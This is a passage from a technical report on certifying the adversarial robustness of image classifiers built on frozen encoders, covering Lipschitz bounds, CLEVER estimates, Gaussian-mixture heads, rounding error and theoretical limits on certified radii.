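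Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but it estimates a probability or an average of bounded values, and the statistical error bounds for these estimates hold for any encoder. No such bound exists for the maximum of an unknown function.

An estimate can still rule out a certificate. If an attack moves the features by more than R_F, every valid stability bound at that perturbation size must also exceed R_F, so comparing the bound with R_F cannot certify the input at that size.

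### CLEVER

The best-known estimate of this kind is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed for whole classifiers. It starts from the local theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides each pairwise margin by L_j, the greatest length of the gradient of the score difference f_c − f_j within a region around the input. The theorem is sound, and Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks, but CLEVER estimates L_j in three steps:

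1. It draws batches of random points from the region and computes the gradient's length at each point.
2. It keeps the largest length from each batch.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as L_j.

The third step comes from extreme-value theory. As batches grow, the distribution of their maxima can approach only three types of curve, of which the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit. The fitted endpoint can be higher than every sampled length, so CLEVER allows for some of what the sample missed. But the theory describes the limit of ever larger batches and doesn't bound the error of a fit to a finite number of batches.

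CLEVER works on large ImageNet networks, and its scores broadly agreed with the sizes of successful attacks. The same group later tested a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, using the runner-up class as the rival. The average score was 0.024, while a strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.101. A valid lower bound must be below the attack's figure, but an invalid score can also fall below it, so this comparison doesn't establish that the scores are valid.

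Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses gradient masking, which hides a network's weaknesses by making its gradients uninformative. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network to round each pixel value to one of 255 steps. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so CLEVER would sample only zeros and rate the network as extremely robust.

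A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theorem doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the constant finite. Sampling could reveal a large gradient if even one of an image's thousands of values landed on a ramp, but the ramps can be made so narrow that the chance of this is as small as we like. CLEVER's output doesn't show whether its samples missed the ramps.

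Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know whether their network contains a staircase. A designer can apply the staircase to each sampled point and then take the gradient of the rest of the network, as if the staircase left its input unchanged. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. The masking didn't raise the average score for the runner-up class, which was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with color channels reduced to 3 bits each, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

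This answers the objection when the designer knows about the masking. But the estimate is still not a bound, and the corrected score no longer describes the complete classifier. With 3-bit color, changing one pixel value by 1/255 can change the network's input by 32/255, or about 0.125, which is more than the average score of 0.102.

Weng and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which computes the gradient at x exactly and estimates only how fast the gradient can change nearby. On the CIFAR-10 network, its average score for the runner-up class was 0.026, close to the first-order score. This version still depends on a sampled maximum, so the same objection applies.

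### Measuring the feature shift with an attack

Nern and colleagues studied the feature shift directly. Their margin criterion is the condition derived earlier, that a prediction cannot change if the feature shift is below R_F. They also proved a bound on how much an attack can raise a classifier's loss.

Both results use the largest feature shift at each input. Its average over a set of inputs is the adversarial sensitivity score, or AS score. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the average increase in loss under attack is at most

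2 · max_j ‖w_j‖₂ · AS.

If the features move by s, the score of class j changes by at most ‖w_j‖₂ · s, and cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Because cross-entropy depends only on score differences, the largest distance between two class weight vectors could replace 2 · max_j ‖w_j‖₂. This would never loosen the bound and could tighten it.

The formula covers the inputs used to compute the AS score. To extend it to the expected loss on new data, Nern and colleagues add B·√(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of inputs, the loss is between 0 and B, and α is the accepted chance of error. With B = 10, n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the extra term is about 0.16.

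Their experiments used two encoders that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). They ran two 20-step attacks, one to raise the classifier's loss and one to move the features as far as possible. The perturbation size was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

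| Encoder | New task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Met the criterion | AS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
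| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

An appendix gives different shares for the CIFAR-100 encoder at the same perturbation size, namely 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%, without explaining the difference.

Every image that met the criterion withstood the attack on the loss, so the results of that attack were consistent with those of the attack on the features. This does not prove that the images are robust, because the feature shifts also came from an attack. If the attack on the loss had changed the prediction for one of these images, it would have had to move the features by at least R_F, farther than the attack on the features did. That would have shown that the attack on the features was too weak, without contradicting the theorem.

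The evidence is firmer for the images that failed the criterion. For 86.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack moved the CIFAR-100 encoder's features too far for the criterion to hold, so no stability bound, however tight, could certify those images at 8/255 by comparison with R_F. The remaining 13.4% is an upper limit on the share that this approach could certify with that encoder and head. At least 28.8% of the images withstood the attack on the loss but failed the criterion.

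Nern and colleagues suggest that attacks on an encoder could lead to robustness guarantees for heads trained on it later. A guarantee would require a proved stability bound instead of an attack.

They also tested the CIFAR-100 encoder at two and three times the original perturbation size. At double the size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.4%, higher than the share of images that met the criterion. They take this as a sign that most of the images that met the criterion also withstood the stronger attack, but the two percentages could describe different images. At triple the size, accuracy was 6.6%.

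#### What the AS score predicts

The AS score needs no labels, so a user can estimate it before training a head. Nern and colleagues compare an encoder's score on its original training data with its score on the new task. The CIFAR-100 encoder scored 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and about the same on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image, and much of its robustness carried over. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where no image withstood the attack. Scores can't be compared between encoders because they depend on feature scale.

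Unfamiliar images seem to raise the score. When Nern and colleagues added increasing blur to CIFAR-100 images, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and accuracy under attack fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. Image size also affects the score. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 × 128 instead of 256 × 256 for the ImageNet encoder lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.7 and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57%, but only 0.2% of the images met the criterion.

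A high score can also be a sign that the encoder needs more training. Fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on Fashion-MNIST raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, where the score was low, reduced accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%.

#### Smaller weights

The loss bound shrinks with the head's weights, so Nern and colleagues retrained the heads with a penalty on large weights. With the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the length of the longest weight vector fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The increase also fell in four of the other five cases and stayed the same in one. The bound was loose. Before the penalty, it allowed an increase of about 8.6 in the CIFAR-10 case, 12 times the observed increase.

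A smaller increase in loss doesn't necessarily mean more robust predictions. Scaling down the whole head also makes the loss less sensitive but leaves R_F unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 case, the loss increase shrank by less than the weights did. The results for the penalized heads include losses but no accuracies under attack, so they don't show whether the penalty made any predictions harder to change.

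### A Gaussian-mixture head

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, combine a proved feature-space radius with an estimated Lipschitz constant. They model the features of each class i as a bell-shaped cloud with center μ_i and covariance matrix Σ_i, which describes the cloud's width in each direction. The score of class i at features z is

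−(z − μ_i)ᵀΣ_i⁻¹(z − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log π_i,

where π_i is the share of inputs in class i. Statisticians call this quadratic discriminant analysis.

The boundaries between classes are curved, but we can still derive a radius. Let c be the winning class and m the margin. For each rival i, define

v_i = Σ_i⁻¹(z − μ_i) − Σ_c⁻¹(z − μ_c) and W_i = Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_c⁻¹.

Moving the features by h changes the pairwise margin by exactly 2h·v_i + hᵀW_i h. Let a be the greatest length of any v_i. Let κ be the size of the most negative eigenvalue of any W_i, or 0 if there is none. A move of length t then leaves a margin of at least m − 2at − κt², so the prediction cannot change while t is below

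m / (a + √(a² + κm)).

Second-order CLEVER has to estimate how fast the gradient changes, but here the score difference is quadratic, so the matrix W_i gives that rate exactly.

If all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and the head is linear, with weights w_i = 2Σ⁻¹μ_i. W_i and κ are then zero, and the radius becomes m/(2a). Since 2‖v_i‖ is the length of the weight difference w_c − w_i, this radius is the margin divided by the length of the largest weight difference. It is exact for two classes, but with more classes, dividing each pairwise margin by the length of its own weight difference can give a larger radius.

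#### An error in the printed theorem

To get an input radius, we divide the feature-space radius by L_x, the encoder's local Lipschitz constant near x. The correct formula is

m / (L_x · (a + √(a² + κm))).

In the paper's Theorem 5.1, L_x multiplies only the square root in the denominator instead of the whole denominator, so the printed formula can give a radius that is too large. For example, take the encoder φ(t) = 4t and two equally common classes with centers 0.5 and −0.5 and variance 1. At t = 0.25, the feature is 1, the margin is 2, a = 1 and κ = 0. The boundary is at t = 0, so the true distance is 0.25. The correct formula gives 2/(4 · 2) = 0.25, while the printed one gives 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4.

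When L_x is greater than 1, the printed radius is always larger than the correct one, but less than twice as large. The proof in the appendix puts L_x in the right place but adds the smallest eigenvalue of the W_i as an extra factor in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero when the covariances are equal. The theorem also doesn't limit the radius to the region where L_x holds.

#### Results and the KL term

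In their experiments, Emmanouilidis and colleagues used FARE-4, a version of CLIP's image encoder fine-tuned to resist attacks. They froze it and trained extra layers on top to produce 128 features that form a round cloud for each class. L_x therefore has to cover both FARE-4 and the extra layers. The researchers estimated it with CLEVER.

They report certified accuracies of 78.2% at radius 0.5 and 40.5% at radius 1 on CIFAR-10, and 45.7% at radius 1 on ImageNet. These figures don't meet this report's definition of certified accuracy, because an underestimate of L_x would make the radii too large. The figures could also be too high if the code follows the printed theorem. The 78.2% is slightly above the 75.0% that Deng and colleagues certified at the same radius with smoothing and adapters, but their result is proved, with a small, known error probability. The estimate also saved little time,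 taking 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image versus 3.0 minutes for ordinary smoothing in the same experiment.

The paper also allows for features that don't exactly follow a Gaussian mixture. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the divergence of the true feature distribution from the fitted mixture is at most ε, the share of inputs with a certificate is at most √(ε/2) lower under the true distribution than under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 lowers that share by at most 10 percentage points, but at 2 the bound is useless because it allows a drop of 100 points.

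This term covers only the mismatch between the two distributions, not errors in L_x or in the certified predictions. It isn't needed to certify a particular input, because the feature-space radius follows from the formula for the scores and is valid even if the features are far from a Gaussian mixture. A poor fit would reduce accuracy or shorten the radii, but it wouldn't make them invalid. In the experiments, the features of every class passed a normality test, but passing doesn't put an upper bound on the divergence.

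### Using the slope at a single point

Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, worked on models that predict how people would rate an image's quality. They run a frozen encoder once, add noise to its features and take the median of the resulting scores. They then convert the protected feature distance σ into an input radius:

σ / ‖J(x)‖₂,

where J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian at x and ‖J(x)‖₂ is its largest singular value.

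Dividing the allowed feature movement by the encoder's largest singular value at x treats the encoder as linear throughout the ball. For example, let φ(t) = t², start at t = 0.1, and suppose the feature may move by 0.5. The slope at 0.1 is 0.2, so the formula gives a radius of 2.5. But the feature has moved by 0.5 once t reaches 0.714, a distance of only 0.614. The singular value at x cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant of a region around x, so the formula never gives a smaller radius than the true constant would. The method abstains when the singular value is below 0.001, which excludes only the flattest points.

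With σ = 0.5, the scores of models that need no reference image had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human ratings, compared with 0.70 for the best method that adds noise to the image. The two methods can have different input radii at the same σ, so this doesn't compare them at equal robustness. Without computing a radius, the method took 33 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.4 seconds for that competitor.

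### Detecting attacks with an estimated constant

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses margins to reject attacked inputs. If the class scores have Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size ε reduces the margin by at most √2·L·ε. An attack must reduce the original margin to zero before it can change the prediction, so the new class can lead by at most √2·L·ε. Rejecting every input with a margin at or below this bound therefore stops every successful attack of size ε or less. It also rejects every unaltered input whose certified radius under the whole-network formula is at most ε.

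If L is proved, the certificate is a full guarantee. For ordinary pretrained classifiers, Zhang and colleagues estimate L from the input and one perturbed copy of it. Their certificate then holds for a given attack only if the estimate is at least L*, which depends on the original input. A researcher who created the attack has that input and can check the condition, but a user who receives only the attacked image can't.

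In tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 0.1, the simpler detector rejected every successful attack, and 76.4% of the attacks met the condition. It also rejected 29.5% of unaltered images. The detector still rejected every attack when the attacks were adaptive, meaning designed against the detector itself, but the share that met the condition fell to 9.0%. Using a larger estimate from several perturbed copies raised that share to 98.0%. Against an ImageNet classifier, up to 2.8% of adaptive attacks changed the prediction and escaped detection. The condition applies to one attack at a time, so these percentages describe the tested attacks and do not guarantee anything about new ones.

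### Rounding errors in proved bounds

Even a proved Lipschitz bound usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. Goodfellow notes that any function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz, because its output changes in jumps. A certificate therefore has to account for rounding both when computing the bound and when running the classifier.

Rounding error is the easier problem to handle. If a layer's true spectral norm is 1.0000001 and the computer returns 1, the claimed radius is slightly too large. We can prevent this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down at every step.

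For the classifier, suppose we can prove that the computed features are always within e of the exact ones. The exact features move by at most L·r, so the computed features move by at most L·r + 2e, because rounding can affect both the original and the changed input. If we calculate R_F exactly from the computed features, the certified radius becomes

(R_F − 2e) / L.

With R_F = 0.4, L = 4 and e = 0.001, the radius falls from 0.1 to 0.0995. Lower precision reduces it more. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, can change a number by 0.4%. For a feature vector of length 10, rounding the final features alone can make e about 0.04, which lowers the radius to about 0.08.

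Rounding in the head reduces the margins in a similar way. Unlike the error in a sampled maximum, rounding error has a known limit at each operation, so a value for e can be proved. The proof has to include the errors from every layer and how much steep layers can magnify them. It also has to allow for graphics processors, which can add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

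## Why are the certified radii small, and what can enlarge them?

A certified radius can be small because the prediction really does change nearby, or because the proof uses too high a bound on how fast the scores can change. Attacks can sometimes show which. In the ResNet-56 example of Brau and colleagues, the prediction changes within a distance of about 0.07, so no proof could certify a larger radius. If the best attack needs a perturbation many times larger than the certified radius, the proof is loose or the attack is weak. With a linear encoder, we can settle this by calculating the exact distance to the boundary and comparing it with the certified radius.

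### How much the conversion formula loses

Suppose the encoder is φ(x) = (10x₁, x₂) and a two-class head has weight difference (0, 1) and a margin of 2. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 10 and the weight difference has length 1, so the conversion formula bounds the change in the score difference by 10 per unit of input and gives a certified radius of 2/10 = 0.2. But the score difference depends only on x₂ and changes by at most 1 per unit, so the true radius is 2.

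If the weight difference were (1, 0) and the margin still 2, the formula would again give 0.2, and this time it would be exact. The two classifiers have the same L, R_F and certified radius, although the first is ten times as robust as the second.

For any linear encoder φ(x) = Wx and weight difference v, the exact ℓ2 radius against one rival is m / ‖Wᵀv‖, while the formula gives m / (‖W‖·‖v‖). The two are equal only when v points in the output direction along which W stretches inputs most.

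*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* also proves the exact version for several classes and for ℓ∞, where the ℓ1 length of Wᵀv replaces its ℓ2 length. The paper's encoders are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and a sparse version in which each direction uses only some of the pixels. PCA's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖Wᵀv‖ = ‖v‖ and the ℓ2 formula gives the exact radius.

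Converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ can make the certified radius much smaller than the exact one. For 784-pixel digits, when v has length 1, the converted bound allows the score to change by √784 = 28 per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. If the head uses one sparse direction with 39 nonzero entries (5% of the pixels), the score can change by at most √39 ≈ 6.2 per unit, so the exact radius is at least about 4.5 times the converted one.

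According to the paper, sparsity also enlarges ℓ2 radii by shrinking W. This doesn't follow, because the paper's definition fixes every row of W at length 1. Any such matrix has a spectral norm of at least 1, and PCA's is already 1.

The experiments used small nonlinear heads, so they measured accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 on handwritten digits, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At size 0.2, accuracy was close to random guessing with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Under small ℓ2 attacks on the digits, the two encoders performed similarly. This pattern fits the exact formulas, although those cover only linear heads.

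### Bounding each score difference directly

For nonlinear encoders, we can avoid some of the loss by bounding each score difference directly, as Hein and Andriushchenko did. Fazlyab and colleagues do this with global bounds K_j and certify the smallest value of m_j(x) / K_j as the radius.

For example, suppose we add ReLU units to the earlier encoder, so that φ(x) = (ReLU(10x₁), ReLU(x₂)), and keep the weight difference (0, 1). Multiplying the norms still gives 10. Applying the LipLT bound to the score difference gives ½·1 + ½·10 = 5.5, and LipSDP gives the true value, 1. LipLT also gives 1 if we first delete the unit that has zero weight in the score difference.

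Even an exact Lipschitz constant can make the certified radius too small, because it measures the score's steepest slope, and the score may fall more slowly on the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score falls at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary. The certified radius then equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. This requires designing the whole network, so it isn't an option for a frozen encoder.

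Local constants reduce the same loss without changing the network. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proved local bounds for feed-forward networks. The bounds stayed close to the global constant for large regions. As the region shrank, they fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the length of the gradient at the region's center, which no valid bound can go below. The drop came at a radius of 1/25 for the most accurate version of the method and 1/125 for a faster one. A certified radius can't exceed the radius of its region, so if a bound is tight only for regions of radius 1/125 or smaller, the tight bound can certify a radius of at most 0.008.

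### How far apart the classes are

Certified balls around inputs with different predictions can't overlap, so two such inputs can both have a radius of r only if they are at least 2r apart. This limit is loose for common image datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

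| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, half the distance is larger than the perturbations researchers usually test.

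Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust within r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. If it moves by less than r, it is still closer to y than to any other class.

They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent. The methods that produced the most robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods.

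The theorem assumes that the separation holds for every possible image, which a finite dataset can't establish. Constructing its classifier also requires knowing all the images in each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist even when it can't be learned from data. The paper constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a perfectly accurate one, and argues that the learner may still be unable to find the robust one.

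### Model size

A second limit concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that fits noisy training data too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates and p the number of parameters. The labels contain noise of variance σ², and the model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the limit, and keeping the constant small requires about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million.

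The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, especially when the input dimension d is large. Such a function matches n noisy labels with a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them can match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². The proof also requires that the weights be of moderate size and that the output change smoothly with them. It applies to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions too, such as one for each class.

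Bubeck and Sellke's version uses squared error and extends to other smooth losses. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension to common classification losses.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this discussion highly speculative. LipNeXt's largest version has two billion. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without isoperimetry, the proved limit drops to about √(n/p). A robust model might then need only as many parameters as there are examples, which is far fewer than nd.

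The law is less informative about a head on a frozen encoder. If the encoder wasn't trained on the new dataset, only the head's weights count toward p. A head with a few thousand weights usually can't fit the noise in a large dataset, so the law doesn't apply to it.

### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived an upper limit on robustness by assuming that a generator produces the images. The generator g takes a list of normally distributed random numbers z and outputs an image g(z). If g has Lipschitz constant M and no class contains more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images with a differently classified image within distance η is at least

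1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2M²)).

At η = 2M, this is 83%. If z has 100 entries, M = 1, and images have about the same length as z, then a typical image has length 10. At least 83% of images could then change class when moved by one-fifth of that length.

Fawzi and colleagues trained such a generator on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness from samples. They calculated that, for any classifier, perturbations of at most 10% of the typical image length would change the class of at least a quarter of images. Attacks on real networks did this with perturbations of only 0.02% of that length for an ordinary network and 0.2% for one trained against attacks. On SVHN, the calculated limit was 36%, and the most robust network reached 1.4%. A tenth of the length of a mid-gray CIFAR-10 image is about 2.8, which is 20 times the radius of 36/255 used in most of the certified results above.

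A smooth generator conflicts with the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues assume. It changes the image gradually as z moves from one class to another, so at some point two nearly identical images must get different labels. Even so, the results in both papers allow much larger radii than current networks achieve.

### Limits that a frozen encoder adds

Images that are far apart as inputs may have similar features, which limits the feature-space margin of every head. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) states this limit for a head with Lipschitz constant K. If the head scores one image at least m above its decision threshold and another at least m below, the scores differ by at least 2m, so the two feature vectors must be at least 2m/K apart. For a two-class linear head, m/K is R_F.

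Dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L turns this into a limit on certified radii. Suppose two images are 10 apart, their features are 2 apart and L = 4. The images are far enough apart for each to have a radius of 5, but the conversion formula can certify both only up to 2/(2 · 4) = 0.25. A tighter bound on the feature shift can raise this limit, but no choice of head can.

Two feature vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. At s = 0.95, this distance is about 0.32, so if the classifier assigns the two images to different classes with the same R_F, that R_F is at most 0.16.

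Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 605,443 images to examine how well 22 frozen encoders separate medical and other images. For each image that showed a medical finding, they compared its average similarity to the five nearest images with the finding and to the five nearest without it, and called the image discordant if those without the finding were more similar. They drew equal numbers of images with and without the finding, so the expected rate of discordant images is 50% when the features contain no information about the finding.

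On chest X-rays, the discordance rate ranged from 27.7% for an encoder trained on such images to 46.3% for an untrained network. It was as low as 2.7% for detecting tumors in tissue samples. Among chest X-rays with the finding, linear heads missed it in 30.1% of the discordant images and 16.5% of the others.

These results show that heads perform worse where the encoder mixes the classes, but they don't test the limit on R_F. One discordant X-ray of a collapsed lung had an average similarity of 0.495 to the nearest images without the finding and 0.290 to the nearest images with it. At a similarity of 0.495, R_F can still be as large as 0.50. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues didn't perturb the images or bound the encoders' Lipschitz constants, so the discordance rate doesn't measure robustness to input changes.

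### Training a better head

With the encoder fixed, some changes raise the certified radius and others only rescale the numbers in the formula.

| Change | R_F | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all the head's weights and constants | same | same | same |
| Multiply all features and adjust the head | scales | scales | same |
| Train a maximum-margin head | rises for the hardest training examples | same | rises for those examples |
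| Retrain with a weight penalty | may rise or fall | same | may rise or fall |
| Merge a final linear layer into the head | changes | changes | same or larger |
| Remove sensitive features | falls if the head needs them | same or smaller | rises if L falls more than R_F |

For two classes that a linear head can separate, a support vector machine (SVM) maximizes the smallest R_F over the training examples. Suppose each class has one training example, with features (0, 0) for one and (4, 3) for the other, which are 5 apart. The SVM places its boundary halfway between them, which gives both an R_F of 2.5, the largest value they can both have.

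Maximizing R_F can still produce a less robust classifier if the encoder stretches some directions more than others. Suppose those features came from the encoder φ(x) = (10x₁, x₂). The SVM's certified radius is 2.5/10 = 0.25 and its true radius is 0.31. A head that uses only the second feature has a smaller R_F (1.5) and a smaller certified radius (0.15), but its true radius is 1.5, about five times the SVM's.

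To avoid this, we can train the head to maximize m_j / K_j, using direct bounds on the score differences. Fazlyab and colleagues make the smallest of these radii easier to optimize by replacing it with

−(1/t) · log Σ_j exp(−t · m_j / K_j).

This is never larger than the smallest radius and, for C classes, is at most log(C − 1)/t smaller. With ten classes and t = 100, the difference is at most 0.022. All rival classes contribute, so training doesn't focus on one at a time. Fazlyab and colleagues trained whole networks this way, but the same formula can be used to train a head alone if the encoder's weights are available for computing K_j.

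*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* compares heads on the same frozen encoders. On handwritten digits with an ordinary encoder, an attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.91 to change the prediction of either a standard linear head or an SVM, so the SVM gave no measurable benefit. The SVM separated each class from all the others combined, which doesn't directly maximize the pairwise distances in R_F. With one prototype per class as the head, the attack needed an average of 1.57. The attacks used a different loss for the prototype head, which may explain part of the difference.

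The paper's certificate for prototypes is also looser than necessary. It uses half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest correct one. For features (0.5, 2), a correct prototype at (1, 0) and a wrong one at (−1, 0), this gives 0.22. The boundary is the line halfway between the prototypes, so the exact R_F is 0.5.

Shrinking the whole head leaves R_F unchanged, so a weight penalty like that of Nern and colleagues helps only if it changes the direction of the weight differences or the position of the boundary. A penalty on ‖w‖² does this when combined with the SVM's loss, and it is the reason SVM training favors wide margins. Comparing R_F on held-out examples before and after adding the penalty shows whether it helps.

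### Choosing and projecting the features

If an encoder ends in a linear layer, merging that layer into the head can enlarge the certified radius without changing any prediction. Suppose the last layer is a matrix A and the rest of the encoder has Lipschitz constant L′. Keeping A in the encoder gives a certified radius of m / (L′·‖A‖·‖v‖). Moving A into the head gives m / (L′·‖Aᵀv‖), which is never smaller. In the first example of this section, the whole encoder is a single linear layer, and merging it into the head raises the certified radius from 0.2 to 2.

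Taking features from before a nonlinear layer requires training a new head. The bound on L usually falls because it covers fewer layers, but earlier features may separate the classes less well, so R_F can fall too. Even the choice of outputs from the same layer matters. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues averaged the features of the image patches instead of using the encoder's summary vector, the discordance rate changed by −2.0 to +7.9 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

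Projecting the features onto fewer directions enlarges the radius if it removes directions that are sensitive to the input but do little to separate the classes. In φ(x) = (10x₁, x₂), dropping the first feature lowers the Lipschitz constant L from 10 to 1. To benefit, we have to compute a new bound for the projected encoder and divide the margin by that instead of by 10. PCA on the features is a risky way to choose the directions because it keeps those that vary most, which may also be the most sensitive to the input.

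### Retraining the encoder

Unlike changing the linear head, retraining the encoder can change the directions it is most sensitive to and move the classes farther apart relative to L. Shrinking all the features lowers L but does not enlarge the certified radii.

The training method in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* adds Gaussian noise to each training image and penalizes the encoder if the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the image. The table shows the effect on a standard linear head.

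| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, Lipschitz training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.24% | 98.36% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.97% | 76.31% | −2.66 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 73.20% | 65.19% | −8.01 |

On MNIST, the average perturbation that an attack needed, which is not a certified radius, rose from 0.91 to 1.79 with the linear head and from 1.57 to 2.93 with prototypes. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 0.194 with prototypes. Training had not met its target there, since 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit, compared with 25% on MNIST.

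Methods that prove their bounds, such as the spectral-norm pretraining of Qu and colleagues, show larger gains. Encoders with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 show even larger gains, but they lose more accuracy as the target radius grows. On ImageNet, raising the target radius from 36/255 to 1 lowered the ordinary accuracy of Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks by 16 percentage points.

More training data can reduce this drawback, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report that adding images from generative models has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite an estimate that uncertified training on CIFAR-10 would need around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach the predicted ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. The best network reached 74% after more than 10²¹ operations.
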